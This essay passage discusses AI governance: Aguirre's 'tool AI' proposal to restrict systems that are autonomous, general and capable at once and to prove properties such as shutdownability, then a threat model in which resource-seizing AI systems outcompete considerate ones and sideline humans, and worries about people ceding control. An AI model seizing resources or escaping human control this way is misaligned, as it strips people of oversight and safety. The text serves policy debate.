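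The physicist Anthony Aguirre would rather not set a date. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* makes the case for "tool AI", which people can reliably control. In Aguirre's view, a system becomes dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and capable at once. A program that plays Go better than any person is capable but narrow, and a small chatbot is general but not very capable. Aguirre would allow systems with one or two of these properties, under stricter rules for those with two, and forbid systems that fully combine all three. Scientists with good tools could still find new medicines. They would find them later, which Aguirre acknowledges is a real drawback, but people could still build superintelligence once they knew how to do it safely, and they couldn't undo a disaster.

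Aguirre also wants numerical guarantees, as in aviation, and ideally mathematical proofs of particular properties, such as that a person can shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre thinks that AI could extend this to much more complex ones. Stating the right property is harder. Engineers can define precisely what it means for a program to stop when someone presses a button, but nobody has a definition of harm precise enough for a computer to check.

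The main difficulty is that developers have already gone past the line. Current frontier models are general, work alone for hours and outperform most experts at hacking. Aguirre asked whether people could manage powerful tools and answered "maybe", adding that they probably could if the tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. Staying with tools now would mean restricting products that companies already sell, and users can turn a general model into an agent with fairly simple software. Still, the idea is useful for deciding what to hold back. For example, a company can give a model less autonomy in AI research without making it worse at everything else.

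Some people doubt that even a smooth takeoff with well-behaved AI would end well. Suppose that early systems care about people, defences keep up with attacks, and everyone agrees to protect the Earth. Over the following decades, AI systems build successors that differ slightly from one another, and those that seize resources fastest build the most successors. If 1% of systems double their resources every year while the rest, which are more considerate, double theirs every two years, the 1% catches up in about 13 years. Unless something restrains these faster-growing systems, their values shape the future, and ordinary humans survive only as long as the systems give up little by leaving them alone. Safeguards that slow this competition without ending it would only postpone that outcome.

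One reply is that intelligent systems would foresee the problem. If the considerate ones start with 99% of the resources, they can agree to restrain the rest, much as states limit violence among their citizens. They would have to act early, while they still held most of the power, and their concern for people would have to survive many rounds of redesign. Another reply is that nobody can plan that far ahead. A person who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could not have designed rules for electricity or nuclear weapons, and a permanent authority strong enough to control all later AI might itself be the disaster. That is a strong argument against planning the future in detail, but the competition would continue even if nobody had a plan for it.

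People may also give up control voluntarily. Zvi warns in *AI #197* that societies would face strong pressure to hand decisions to a superintelligence, even an aligned one, because each known alternative looks worse in some way. Alignment research could succeed completely and still leave that choice open, so people will have to spend some of the time that safeguards gain deciding what they want to keep control of.
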